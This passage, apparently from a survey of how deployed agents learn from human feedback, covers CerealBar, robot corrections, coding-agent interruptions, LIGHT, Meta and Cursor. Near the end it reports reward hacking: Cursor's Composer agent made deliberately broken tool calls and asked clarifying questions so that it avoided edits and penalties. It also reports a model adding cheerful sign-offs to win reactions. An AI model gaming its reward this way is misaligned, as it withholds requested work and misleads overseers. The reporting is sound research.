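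Suhr and Artzi (2023) worked on the timing problem in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*. They used CerealBar, a game in which two players move around a three-dimensional world and collect sets of matching cards. A human leader types instructions for the agent to follow. At each step, the agent moves forward or backward, turns left or right, or stops if it considers the instruction complete. While the agent acts, the leader can press one button to approve and another to disapprove, as often as they like. A "reboot" button ends the current instruction and deletes any others in the queue, so the agent doesn't have to guess whether the leader wants it to stop.

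Approving or disapproving doesn't change what the agent does next. The presses become training data for the next round. The system subtracts 0.2 seconds from the time of each press to allow for the leader's reaction time, then assigns the press to the action that was under way at that moment. Approval counts as +1 and disapproval as −1, and the reward for action *i* is

*r*ᵢ = sign of the sum of *f*ⱼ, over all presses *j* with *t*ᵢ < *w*ⱼ − 0.2 ≤ *t*ᵢ₊₁.

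Here *f*ⱼ is the value of a press, *w*ⱼ is when it happened, and *t*ᵢ is when the action began.

Suppose the agent steps forward at 10.0 seconds and starts turning left at 10.6, and the leader presses "disapprove" at 10.7. The adjusted time is 10.5, so the step forward gets a reward of −1. Without the adjustment, the left turn would get the −1, although the leader had seen only 0.1 seconds of it.

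Only 63% of actions received feedback, partly because leaders may wait to see where the agent is heading. If an action has no reward, the system therefore gives it the reward of the next action that has one, looking up to eight actions ahead. It doesn't do this when the leader disapproved of a stop, presumably because the route may have been fine even if the agent stopped in the wrong place. Other rules filter out feedback that is probably misleading, such as approval for completing a set of cards that don't match. With these rules, 82% of actions had a reward, and about 7% of the rewards were wrong, the same as before.

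### The update rule

Suhr and Artzi treat each step as a contextual bandit. This is a learning problem in which the learner sees a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward for that action alone. Training maximises the immediate reward and ignores how an action affects later ones. For each action, it adjusts the model's parameters θ in the direction

*c* × *r* × ∇ log π(*a* | *x*, *o*; θ),

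where *x* is the instruction, *o* is what the agent could see and *a* is the action it took. The last part, ∇ log π, is the direction that makes the action more probable. A reward of +1 moves the parameters that way, and a reward of −1 moves them the opposite way.

The factor *c* is the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it, capped at 1. It matters most for actions the leader disapproved of. As an action's probability approaches zero, its logarithm falls ever more steeply, so without *c*, training would push hardest against mistakes the agent had already stopped making. If the agent made a wrong turn with probability 0.5 and training has reduced this to 0.05, *c* is 0.1 and the push is a tenth as strong as it would be without *c*.

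### Eleven rounds

The first version of the agent learned from 8,790 instructions in games between two people, with a reward of +1 for every action. Suhr and Artzi then ran 11 rounds with crowd workers and retrained the agent from scratch on all the data after each one. The rounds included 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions and cost about $16,000. Other workers judged a sample of 800 instructions per round, and every instruction that a leader had rebooted counted as a failure. The share of instructions the agent carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. Progress began to level off after the sixth round.

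Some of this gain came from the leaders, who learned what the agent could handle and, for example, gave fewer instructions that involved several cards. To measure this effect, the researchers deployed the first and last versions side by side without telling leaders which one they had. The first version now got 70.4% right and the last 83.6%, so the leaders' adaptation accounted for about 4 points of the gain and the training for about 13.

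Most kinds of error became less common, but the share of instructions with unnecessary steps stayed around 6%. This may be a drawback of rewarding each action separately, since every step of a detour can look reasonable by itself.

In a second experiment, the researchers compared several versions over up to five rounds. One version learned from additional games between two people instead of from feedback, with the same number of games per round. It did about as well as the version that learned from button presses, even though presses carry much less information than demonstrations. A likely reason is that the presses respond to what the current agent does, including its mistakes, whereas many demonstrations show things it can already do.

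Learning from disapproval also helped. In the fourth round, the full method was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a version that ignored disapproval. Another version started with only a quarter of the demonstrations and improved from 34.8% to 64.2% in five rounds. But leaders rated only 2% of its games positively in the first round, and few people would keep using an assistant that started this badly.

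### Marks on a recording

Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoided the problem of reaction time by collecting feedback afterwards. In a simulated house full of toys and household objects, a person spent five minutes giving an agent instructions or asking it questions. Raters later watched recordings from the agent's viewpoint and clicked on moments when it made progress or a mistake. If the person had asked for a tissue roll in the bathtub, a rater might mark picking up the roll as progress and dropping it on the floor as a mistake.

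The raters made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 recordings, or about 14 per recording. The researchers compared moments within the same recording rather than asking raters to choose the better of two recordings, as is common with written answers, because the recordings involved different rooms, requests and conversations. A positive mark between two moments means the rater prefers the later one, and a negative mark means they prefer the earlier one.

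A reward model learned to give each moment a value *U*, based on everything the agent had seen and heard so far. Its training maximised the average of

log σ( *U*(preferred moment) − *U*(other moment) ),

where σ turns the difference into a probability, as in preference training. The reward for each step is the change in value, *U*(next moment) − *U*(current moment).

Suppose the value is 0 at the start, 1.5 when the agent picks up the tissue roll, 0.5 after the agent drops it, and 3 once the roll is in the bathtub. Each reward is the change in value, so the rewards are 1.5, −1 and 2.5. They add up to 3, the difference between the last value and the first. An agent therefore can't build up a large reward by repeatedly picking up the roll and dropping it, as long as the value falls with each drop.

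The reward model might also learn to reward picking things up regardless of what the person had asked for. To discourage this, the researchers often replaced the instruction or the agent's replies with ones from another recording and treated the result as a mistake.

An agent that had learned by imitating people then practised with this reward. The system recreated the start of a recorded session and replayed what the person had said and done, while the agent acted freely. The replayed person couldn't respond to anything new, so the agent couldn't learn to ask clarifying questions this way.

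In live tests, people judged the trained agent successful 89% of the time, or 93% of the success rate of human players in the same role. On a scripted task of putting one object next to another, it succeeded about twice as often as the agent that only imitated people. The gains were larger for physical tasks than for answering questions. Agents that practised with scripted rewards for six scripted tasks did well on them but badly with people, whose requests were more varied.

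The team also repeated the whole process twice for requests to build a tower, with 55,000 recordings in the first round and 66,000 in the second. After the second round, the agent did better than people on this task.

When raters mark an agent's behavior, they tend to judge what they can see at the time. If reaching a goal requires a step that usually looks like a mistake, such as taking apart a tower to fix its base, the agent may learn to avoid that step. The marks also come too late to help the person affected by a mistake.

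### Talking to a robot as it moves

In *Interactive Language*, Lynch, Wahid and colleagues (2022) built a robot that people can guide by voice as it pushes blocks around a table. It learned from about 299,000 short demonstrations with written descriptions. The robot chooses a new movement five times a second, based on the camera image and the latest command, so a person can say "nudge the triangle a bit left" and it changes course at once. Blocks already in place stay there, and the robot has no old plan to revise.

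The drawback is that the person does the planning. With live guidance, the robot completed 85% of longer tasks, such as arranging the blocks into a shape, compared with 25% when the person had to choose all the commands in advance. People gave an average of 15 commands when guiding the robot live and 6.5 when choosing in advance, so some of the gain came from giving more help. The robot doesn't train on these corrections, so the next person has to give the same guidance again.

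Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, made the corrections last. Their two-armed robot has a high-level policy that looks at the scene and chooses an instruction in words, such as "pick up the sponge", and a low-level policy that turns the instruction into movements. Corrections work as follows:

1. The user says "stop", which pauses the robot.
2. The user then says what to do, for example "move a bit to the left". This replaces the high-level policy's instruction, and the low-level policy carries it out.
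3. The system saves the correction with the camera images, including those from two seconds before the user spoke, to allow for reaction time.
4. The researchers later retrain the high-level policy on the original data and the corrections. The low-level policy stays the same.

The robot doesn't have to interpret "stop", because in this system it always means a correction will follow. The method also doesn't need recordings of the correct arm movements, since the user's words are the correct output for the high-level policy.

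The researchers tested the robot on packing a bag, preparing trail mix and cleaning a plate, with 20 trials each. Live corrections raised the success rate by 15 to 50 percentage points, depending on the task and how much of it the robot had to finish. After retraining, the robot's success rate without any help was 15 to 45 points higher than it had been originally. It had begun to correct itself with instructions such as "open the gripper wider" before trying again. But even with a person correcting it, the robot was far from perfect, because a good instruction doesn't help if the low-level policy can't carry it out. Chen and colleagues, who built ARCHITECT, also note that the approach requires special data and training to produce the original policies.

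Newer robot policies can interpret more commands, but they can still be bad at switching tasks partway through. *RoboThink* (2026) tested robots that received the right instruction after starting the wrong task. When that instruction came after only three short sequences of movements, one policy completed the new task 7% of the time. It had learned each task from the task's usual starting position, but the arm had since moved. When the robot retraced its movements before starting the new task, success rates rose to 91% and 100% for the two policies tested.

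Retracing discards the work done so far, which is no loss if that work was for the wrong task. But it is only possible when the robot can reverse its actions. If a robot is about to pour nuts onto the table, a person has to speak up before it does, as some users did in Shi and colleagues' study.

*RoboThink* also tested whether policies respond to the content of a correction. One policy, Fast-WAM, changed its movement when given a description of how the arm was drifting off course, but it moved the same way when given the opposite description. The RoboThink policy moved in nearly the right direction in both cases. A language model appears to have written the feedback, so the tests don't show how well the robot would handle a person's wording. The corrections change only the current attempt.

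Another approach is to leave the robot's policy unchanged and learn which instructions to give it. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) trains a separate model to choose the wording by trying different sequences of instructions and measuring how much better the robot does with each than with the original request repeated throughout. The model also learns to avoid rewording requests in unfamiliar situations, where new wording might make things worse. This resembles retraining Shi and colleagues' high-level policy, but the training signal comes from the robot's results instead of a person.

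All these systems assume that the person is right. In *Knowing When to Yield* (2026), an agent in a text-based world instead treats a factual correction as a hypothesis. Before changing its plan, the agent checks the correction against what it has observed and looks for more evidence if necessary.

### How people interrupt coding agents

Coding agents now provide the best record of how people correct agents during real work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions that developers agreed to share. Users of one agent, Claude Code, interrupted it in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they pushed back after it had finished, for example by correcting it or reporting that something didn't work. Half of the turns lasted less than about 20 seconds, which may explain why people usually waited for the agent to finish.

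Interrupting seems to be a skill that people learn. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, reports in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) that new users interrupt it in about 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let it take more actions without approval. Apparently they stop checking every action in advance and instead intervene when something looks wrong. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 57% watched the agent's output and intervened as needed, mainly when the agent strayed from what they had asked for.

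### How well agents change course

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested this directly with 165 tasks on websites such as an online shop, a map and a forum. They first let an agent carry out an incomplete or incorrect request and counted its actions. They then replayed the first 60% of those actions, inserted a message from a simulated user and let the agent continue. The message added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition.

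The table shows the results for added requirements. The first column gives the share of tasks in which an agent that never received the message still met the final request.

| Model | Success without the message | Success with the message | Average actions, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% | 11.1 / 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% | 13.2 / 14.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% | 14.8 / 14.7 |
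| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% | 14.3 / 14.4 |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% | 13.1 / 13.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% | 11.5 / 11.0 |

The total number of actions hardly changed. Starting over after the interruption would usually have taken several more, so the agents seem to have built on their earlier work. Most successes came within ten actions of the message. When the message corrected a mistake, success depended almost entirely on taking it into account. When it withdrew a condition, agents often succeeded without doing so, and the message mainly helped them finish sooner.

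An agent can understand a message without acting on it properly. In one failure, the user wanted to compare walking and driving times to a university, then added that the trip would start from a place called Randyland. The agent acknowledged this but left the old starting point in the map's "From" field, so it reported times for the wrong route. A successful agent kept the destination, which was still valid, but changed the starting point and had the map recalculate the routes before answering.

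The study doesn't show how much harm the interruptions did, because it didn't test the same agents with the complete request from the start. Some failures may have happened simply because the tasks were difficult. The models also date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. On the other hand, the messages never made finished work invalid, so the agents didn't have to cancel an order or delete a post, as a real change of mind can require.

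Real coding sessions suggest that agents usually correct their mistakes only after the user objects. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The most common problem, in 38% of episodes, was that the agent had broken an explicit instruction. Only 9% of the episodes had a visible resolution, although many of the others may have ended well without anyone saying so. In 91% of the episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and in 3% it noticed the problem unprompted.

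These corrections may not last beyond the session. A session was followed by one with such an episode in the same project 52% of the time if it had one itself, and 34% of the time if it did not. Part of this gap is probably because some projects are harder than others, but the same kinds of problem also tended to return.

Tang and colleagues found only 11 episodes with damage that was hard to reverse, such as an agent deleting work that the developer hadn't saved to the project's history. To prevent such damage, the developer has to interrupt before the agent acts, which they can't do if they aren't watching. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that agents should recognise important decisions and present them to the user, instead of working alone or needing constant supervision. Developers seem to want this. In the survey, 65% wanted the agent to check with them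 before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. In Baumann and colleagues' sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.

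## Improving over repeated rounds with players and users

A correction in one session helps the next user only if somebody collects it and trains the agent on it. Researchers and companies usually do this in rounds of deployment and retraining, as Sun and colleagues did with their block-world agent.

A new round can be better than the last because it adds data from what people do with the system, rather than what its designers expected, and this data includes the current model's mistakes. A better model may also keep people talking for longer, which produces still more data. But people also get better at using the system, which can raise its scores even if the model hasn't improved.

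### A game that collects conversations

In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) tested the cycle with a free online role-playing game based on LIGHT, a medieval fantasy world. A player and a model each receive a character with a backstory, then talk for six turns each. The player can then move elsewhere to meet a new character, wait for one to arrive, switch to a different pair of characters or stop playing. Another model awards stars for how well the player's lines fit the situation, and a leaderboard shows players' total stars.

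The model playing the other character picks its lines from a fixed list, so the researchers could check it for offensive language. In the first round, the model had learned only from about 111,000 lines of conversation between paid crowd workers. The researchers added 50,982 lines from players for the second round and another 180,010 for the third. By then, 13,188 people had played.

The researchers gave a model 20 possible lines and measured how often it picked the one the player had typed. On conversations from the game, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 84.6% and then to 87.6%. On the crowd workers' conversations, it rose only from 87.1% to 87.7%. So the model mostly learned from the new data how players talk, which is quite different from how crowd workers talk. Players used the word "smiles" 13 times as often as crowd workers did, "stab" more than eight times as often and "u" 28 times as often,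 and they talked less about fields and harvests.

Shuster and colleagues paid for advertisements but not for the conversations, so each line from a player cost about a fifth as much as a crowdsourced one. Training on players' lines also gave higher accuracy on game conversations, 83.6% compared with 80.6% for the same amount of crowdsourced data. Reaching 80.6% with players' lines cost less than an eighth as much as with crowdsourced lines. The test conversations came from the game too, which favours the players' lines, but the model was meant to be used in the game.

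Even careless players helped, since accuracy fell slightly, from 87.1% to 86.7%, when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring conversations, most of which were unfinished.

### More accurate but less fun

The researchers also recorded how often players went on to another conversation, because accuracy doesn't measure whether people like talking to a model. They ran several models at once and assigned them at random. Depending on the model, players continued 68% to 75% of the time.

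| Change | Effect on how often players continued, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Training on players' lines as well | +1.3 ± 0.7 |
| Training the model not to repeat the conversation | +2.6 ± 1.3 |
| Controlling how generic its lines are | +2.5 ± 1.1 |
| Offering three ways to continue instead of one | +3.3 ± 1.6 |
| Using a model seven times larger | −3.2 ± 0.7 |

Retraining helped, though less than a better menu did. These figures come from the second round, so they don't show whether the third round's more accurate models kept players for longer.

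A small increase in this rate produces more data. If players have a 73% chance of continuing after each conversation, they have 1/(1 − 0.73), or about 3.7, conversations on average. At 74.3%, they have about 3.9, so the same advertising yields 5% more data and the cycle reinforces itself only slowly.

The result for the larger model surprised the researchers, so they asked crowd workers to talk to both models and mark the faults in each line. The larger model contradicted itself less, went off topic less and confused its character or location in 5.3% of lines, compared with 9.1% for the smaller one. But workers marked 5.3% of its lines as repetitive or boring, compared with 2.1% for the smaller model. Its lines were also two words shorter on average. Unpaid players have little reason to keep talking to a dull character, though they can forgive one that forgets where it is.

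### When an agent can copy people

The LIGHT models learned by imitating the players' lines, including their replies to bad lines from the model. This works because the model also plays characters, so a player's line is an example of what it might say. Similarly, the self-feeding chatbot could copy its satisfied users because both sides were making small talk. In LIGHT, copying the model's own lines worked much less well, giving 74.0% accuracy on game conversations, compared with 86.1% from copying the players' lines.

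An assistant and its user have different roles, so a model that copies customers who type "Where is my refund?" will learn to ask about refunds. The customer's message may still show whether the last answer was good, but the system needs a way to turn that reaction into a training signal.

### Watching people follow instructions

One option is to observe what people do. *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (Kojima, Suhr and Artzi, 2021) used CerealBar, the card game in which Suhr and Artzi later collected button presses. Here, though, the system was the leader and a person followed its instructions. A planning program chose the cards the person should collect and the path to them, and a language model then described this plan in words.

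The person saw only the instruction and the part of the world in front of them. Afterwards they saw their route from above and answered two yes-or-no questions, about whether they had followed the instruction correctly and whether it was grammatical. The system turned each attempt into training examples with three rules:

- If either answer was no, the instruction was a bad description of the planned path.
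- If both answers were yes, the instruction was a good description of the path the person took.
- If both answers were yes and the person also did what the system had planned, the instruction was a good description of the planned path too.

Suppose the plan is to collect a card with red stars, but the model writes "get the blue card by the pond". The person does exactly that and answers yes to both questions. The instruction didn't match the plan, but it correctly describes the walk to the blue card, so the model can learn from it as an example that no person had to write.

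Training made good descriptions more probable and bad ones less probable. Kojima and colleagues gave each bad description less weight as it became less probable, so that the bad ones would not dominate training. Without this weighting, the system was largely unusable. Suhr and Artzi later used the same weighting.

The model started with 7,147 instructions from games between people. Over 14 rounds of about 100 games each, the share of instructions that led people to do what the system intended rose from 44.7% to 79.3%. Instructions to collect three cards worked less than 2% of the time at first and 33% at the end, with most of the progress after about the eighth round. Early models rarely produced good three-card instructions, so they had few to learn from. The whole experiment cost $2,895.

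In the last round, the researchers brought back the original model without telling players which model they had. It succeeded 45.1% of the time, almost exactly as often as in the first round, so the improvement didn't come from players getting better at the game. When Suhr and Artzi ran the same kind of check, they found that people's adaptation accounted for about 4 points of the gain. The difference may come from the roles, since a leader can learn to give instructions the agent can handle, but a follower can't do much about an instruction that names the wrong card.

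The two questions mattered less than the behaviour. In a shorter experiment, a version that ignored the answers and checked only whether people completed the task improved about as much as the full method. The method also did better overall than training on an equal amount of new instructions written by people, although this may be partly because people plan their routes differently from the planning program.

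The model's vocabulary also shrank and its instructions got shorter, which removed many errors but also some useful details, such as landmarks. Among 100 failed instructions from the first round, 8 left out something the person needed, compared with 26 out of 100 from the last round. Failures had become much rarer by then, so the share of all instructions that failed this way rose only from about 5% to 7%. But this was the only kind of error in the analysis that became more common.

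The training signal probably encouraged this. If an instruction leaves out a landmark but the person looks around and finds the card anyway, the system records a success but not the extra effort. Each round also added more of the model's own sentences to its training data, which would reinforce the words it already used most.

### Reading feedback in the next message

Most assistants receive their users' messages but have no record of what the users do next. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) had a model review its past conversations and infer from the user's later messages whether each of its actions had been right.

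They tested this with a game in which a person and the model see the same ten abstract shapes in different orders. The person has 20 turns to get the model to select three to five particular shapes. The shapes are hard to describe (one could be a bat, a lowercase "w" or a spaceship), so people tend to proceed in steps and react to each selection, for example by approving it, rewording the description or telling the model to try again.

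The researchers first trained IDEFICS2-8B, an open model that handles text and images, on 25 games between people. Each round then went as follows:

1. The model plays about 330 games with crowd workers, who don't rate anything.
2. The original IDEFICS2-8B, without any training on the game, reads the text of the conversations and labels each action as good or bad. One version of the method also allows "neutral".
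3. The researchers retrain the playing model on the labeled actions from all rounds so far.

The model that judges the actions is no better at the game than the one that took them, but it can judge them from the person's reaction. It only has to recognise that "not again" is a complaint and that moving on to the next shape is a sign of success, which is possible without working out which shape looks like a bat. When it labeled an action as good, the person's reaction had been positive or neutral more than 90% of the time.

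The model's win rate rose from 31% to 82% over six rounds, and the average game length fell from 8.9 turns to 6.7. The original model won 33% of its games when the researchers brought it back for the last round, so again the players' experience doesn't explain the gain. Progress stalled in the fourth and fifth rounds, then resumed. Pairs of people won every game.

The best version trained only on the actions labeled as good. Versions that also used the bad ones did worse, whereas Suhr and Artzi found that disapproval helped. The number of available actions may explain the difference. Suhr and Artzi's agent chose among five possible moves at each step, so ruling one out was quite informative. Ten shapes allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 selections, so ruling one out reveals very little about which is right.

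Jin and colleagues also learned from users' follow-up messages in RLHI, but they used the messages to rewrite the answers. Chen and colleagues kept only a label for each action, which loses most of the information in a message such as "no, the one with the longer tail". As a next step, they suggest recovering a written explanation instead. Their model learned only this game, and it probably became worse at other tasks.

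The method can't label the last action of a game, since no message follows it. This could be a bigger problem for an ordinary assistant, because many users get their answer and leave without replying.

### Which kind of feedback to collect

If people are willing to give feedback deliberately, designers have to decide what kind to ask for. Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, compared several kinds of feedback, using chatbots that search the internet. They first asked 152 crowd workers for tasks they would want such a chatbot to help with, and collected 1,108, from finding healthy recipes to choosing gravel for a driveway. Workers then tried to complete these tasks with a chatbot and gave feedback after each of its replies.

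Workers marked each reply as satisfactory or not. If it wasn't, they described the problem in their own words and chose what the chatbot should have done differently. If the search query was bad, they wrote a better one. If the chatbot had missed something in the search results, they selected the relevant passage. For any other problem, they wrote a better reply. The chatbot used this correction, so the conversation could continue even if the chatbot was bad at the task.

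The researchers trained two chatbots, each with about 3 billion parameters, on different parts of this feedback. The last two columns show how often new workers found nothing wrong with a reply.

| Feedback used | What workers had to provide | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Free-form comments | A description of what was wrong | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Corrected answers | A better reply | 40.3% | 52.2% |
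| Good or bad | One click | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Component-level | The type of fault, and a better query, passage or reply | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Component-level, plus good or bad | Both of the above | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Component-level feedback did well because it solves part of the credit assignment problem, as the questions in Sun and colleagues' block world did. Its lead over corrected answers was larger for SeeKeR (4.5 points) than for BlenderBot 2 (1.7 points), probably because SeeKeR writes a query, finds the relevant information and replies in separate steps, so each correction can train the step it belongs to. But part of this lead may come from having more data, since component-level training could use 5,179 search queries and 6,875 passages in addition to the 6,601 corrected replies in the first round of training data.

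The weak result for free-form comments is more surprising, since a sentence should carry more information than a click. SeeKeR improved by only 2 points with comments, a difference that could be due to chance, and by 6.2 points with clicks. The training methods probably explain the gap. For comments, Xu and colleagues trained the chatbot to predict what the worker had written, as Hancock and colleagues did with the self-feeding chatbot. For clicks, their best method was DIRECTOR, which estimates how likely each possible next word is and how likely it is to belong in a good reply. It combines both estimates as it writes, so the feedback directly affects the choice of words.

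The table therefore compares combinations of feedback and method. A click was more useful than a comment with the methods of 2022, but this doesn't mean that comments contain less to learn. Current models can rewrite an answer in response to a comment, which these chatbots were probably too weak to do well.

Xu and colleagues also ran a second round, training SeeKeR on feedback about the improved chatbots. Its replies then matched good ones slightly more closely than after the first round. The feedback also remained useful for a much larger model, so a company that replaces its model doesn't necessarily have to collect new feedback. BlenderBot 3, with 175 billion parameters, trained on the component-level corrections that people had given to the small chatbots, along with other conversations. Workers found nothing wrong with 64.8% of its replies, compared with 43.0% for OPT-175B, a general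 language model of the same size that was given only a few examples.

The workers were all paid and had agreed to explain every bad reply. Xu and colleagues expect that asking ordinary users for this much detail would drive some away, and that lighter or more natural feedback would suit a public product better.

Researchers soon tested this with a public chatbot. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes its "continual learning" as a series of large batches, with no changes to the model while people use it. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) found that a version trained on the public's conversations and feedback did better than the original in human evaluations, though it still had problems. It also notes that as models overtake the average person in many areas, people find it harder to give feedback that improves them.

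### Products that learn from reactions

Companies with millions of users can collect far more interactions than a research group, but each interaction usually contains much less information, because people rarely explain what they think of an answer. They click a symbol, keep typing or leave.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a version of its Meta AI assistant on heart reactions, which users can give by pressing on a message. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a model to predict from the conversation whether a reply would receive a heart. They then used its prediction as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety from models trained on experts' judgments.

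Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the average prediction correlated at 0.95 with changes in how many hearts users gave, so the company can predict in advance whether a new version will get more hearts. In a live test, a version that gave hearts a moderate weight received 9.7% more than the standard version, and one with three times that weight received 28% more. Since the starting rate was 0.1% of messages, a 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages.

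The improvement came with lower helpfulness and safety scores and noticeably more cheerful replies. Users often give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so when hearts were given too much weight, the model began adding closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Meta's researchers preferred the moderate version.

A later project at Meta relied less on users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The model trains on situations from users' conversations, but its main reward comes from trained annotators who compare replies. The researchers found users' signals too noisy for this role, even after heavy filtering. They kept two of the several signals they tried, a thumbs up and whether the user continued within ten minutes, but used them only to help select training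 examples.

The selection also protects less common uses by capping each character at 3% of the conversations. Without this cap, training would concentrate on the most popular characters, and the rarer ones would improve only incidentally.

Seven of the eight model versions Meta released between July 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement in week-long tests. The best results were rises of 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The model also stayed in character better, with instruction violations falling from 26.6% to 5.8%. Engagement, like the continue rate in LIGHT, is a reasonable goal for entertainment. When people use an assistant to get something done, a longer conversation may just mean that the first answer was bad.

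### New versions within hours

The coding tool Cursor gets a clearer signal, because programmers either use its code or don't. Its Tab model predicts the next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

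0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model should therefore make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The calculation is similar to the one for clarifying questions, with the annoyance of a bad suggestion in place of the drawback of asking.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the gain was mostly in interrupting programmers less.

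Cursor's training method assumes that the current model produced the suggestions it learns from, so after each update the company has to deploy the new version to get fresh data, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. It can collect enough data this quickly because it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Kojima and colleagues had only about 100 games per round, so they retrained on the data from all earlier rounds.

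*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to Composer, Cursor's coding agent. The system converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and checks with tests that it hasn't become worse. It can release a new version about every five hours. In a comparison run with real users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

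The team also found two loopholes in the reward. At first, the team discarded examples with incorrect tool calls, so the agent learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. The agent also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the team changed the reward.

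Jackson and colleagues argue that such loopholes are harder to exploit with real users than in a simulation, because people who want working code will complain. This seems right when users notice the failure and the reward includes it. But although the system had been collecting users' reactions all along, the team still had to monitor the number of edits to spot the second loophole.

Learning from users also hasn't replaced practice on synthetic tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) describes a later version trained on 25 times as many of these tasks as Composer 2. Many start with a working program from which an agent has removed a feature, and the model has to rebuild it. When the model makes a particular mistake, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, the training system adds a short written hint at that point. It uses the hint much as OpenClaw-RL does, though OpenClaw-RL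 gets its hints from responses such as a user's reply.

### What people agree to

People supply this data on very different terms. To enter the LIGHT game, players had to agree to let the researchers use and publish their conversations. In the terms, the researchers told players not to share personal information, and they published only the players' messages. Playing a character also gave players less reason to talk about themselves. Kojima and colleagues paid workers 15 cents per game, plus 10 cents for each instruction if they followed the guidelines.

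When a programmer rejects a suggestion in Cursor, the reaction is a by-product of ordinary work, so it is realistic and cheap to collect. People can therefore train a model without thinking about it. In its posts about Tab and Composer, Cursor explains how it uses these reactions, but not what users have agreed to or how they can decline. Nie and colleagues write that Meta filters conversations for privacy and safety before selecting any for training. Filtering limits what the model can learn about a person, but it doesn't replace that person's permission.

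Shuster et al. and Xu et al. published their conversations, so anyone can test a new method on them, but Meta describes its data as proprietary. Most of what people now teach assistants in conversation is probably available only to the companies that run those assistants.

### Rounds without users

*SIMA 2* takes people out of most of the cycle. The agent first learned from recordings of paid players who had given informed consent. In a new game, it then improves with the help of two other Gemini models. One looks at the current situation and sets a task that the agent can probably manage. The other watches a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent trains on the scored attempts and tries again. Google DeepMind (2025) adds that this experience can also train the next version of the agent.

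The team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had never trained on. At first, the agent succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. After several rounds, it reached the success threshold on all of them and scored higher on average than people with hours of experience in the game. The same model provided both the training reward and these scores, so some of the gain could come from the agent learning what that model rates highly.

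A separate test is more convincing. The team let Gemini choose the tasks and concentrate on skills the agent was bad at, such as using the crafting menu. People then guided the trained agent through the game step by step. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. In another experiment, the agent practised in city scenes generated by Genie 3, a model that creates interactive worlds. It also improved at most tasks in natural landscapes, where it hadn't practised.

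This approach suits the long tail in one respect, because Gemini can invent and judge tasks that no user has ever asked for. Human judgment enters mainly through the scoring instructions, which the team adjusted until the scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of videos. That works for tasks whose result most people would recognise. Gemini can judge from a video whether a campfire has gone out, but not whether a finished house is too big for the player who wanted it.

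## When human feedback misleads the learner

Most of these methods depend on people's reactions being a reasonable guide to what the agent should do. Feedback can mislead an agent in four ways. It may be vague or wrong. It may come from someone who wants to do damage. People may reward an answer because it pleases them, even though a less welcome one would have been right. Even if the feedback is honest and accurate, the people who give it may want different things from the people who don't. A defence against one problem can be useless against another, or make it worse.

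### Vague and mistaken comments

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested how much a model can learn from what users happen to write. They used conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare chatbots. They classified each user message after the first as praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, saying the answer was wrong, saying how to fix it, or asking for missing information.

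For large samples, GPT-4o-mini identified the feedback after seeing a few examples. In a check against hand-labeled conversations, only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback, and it found only 36% of the feedback. Well over half of the messages in that check were feedback, so picking messages at random would apparently have matched the 61%.

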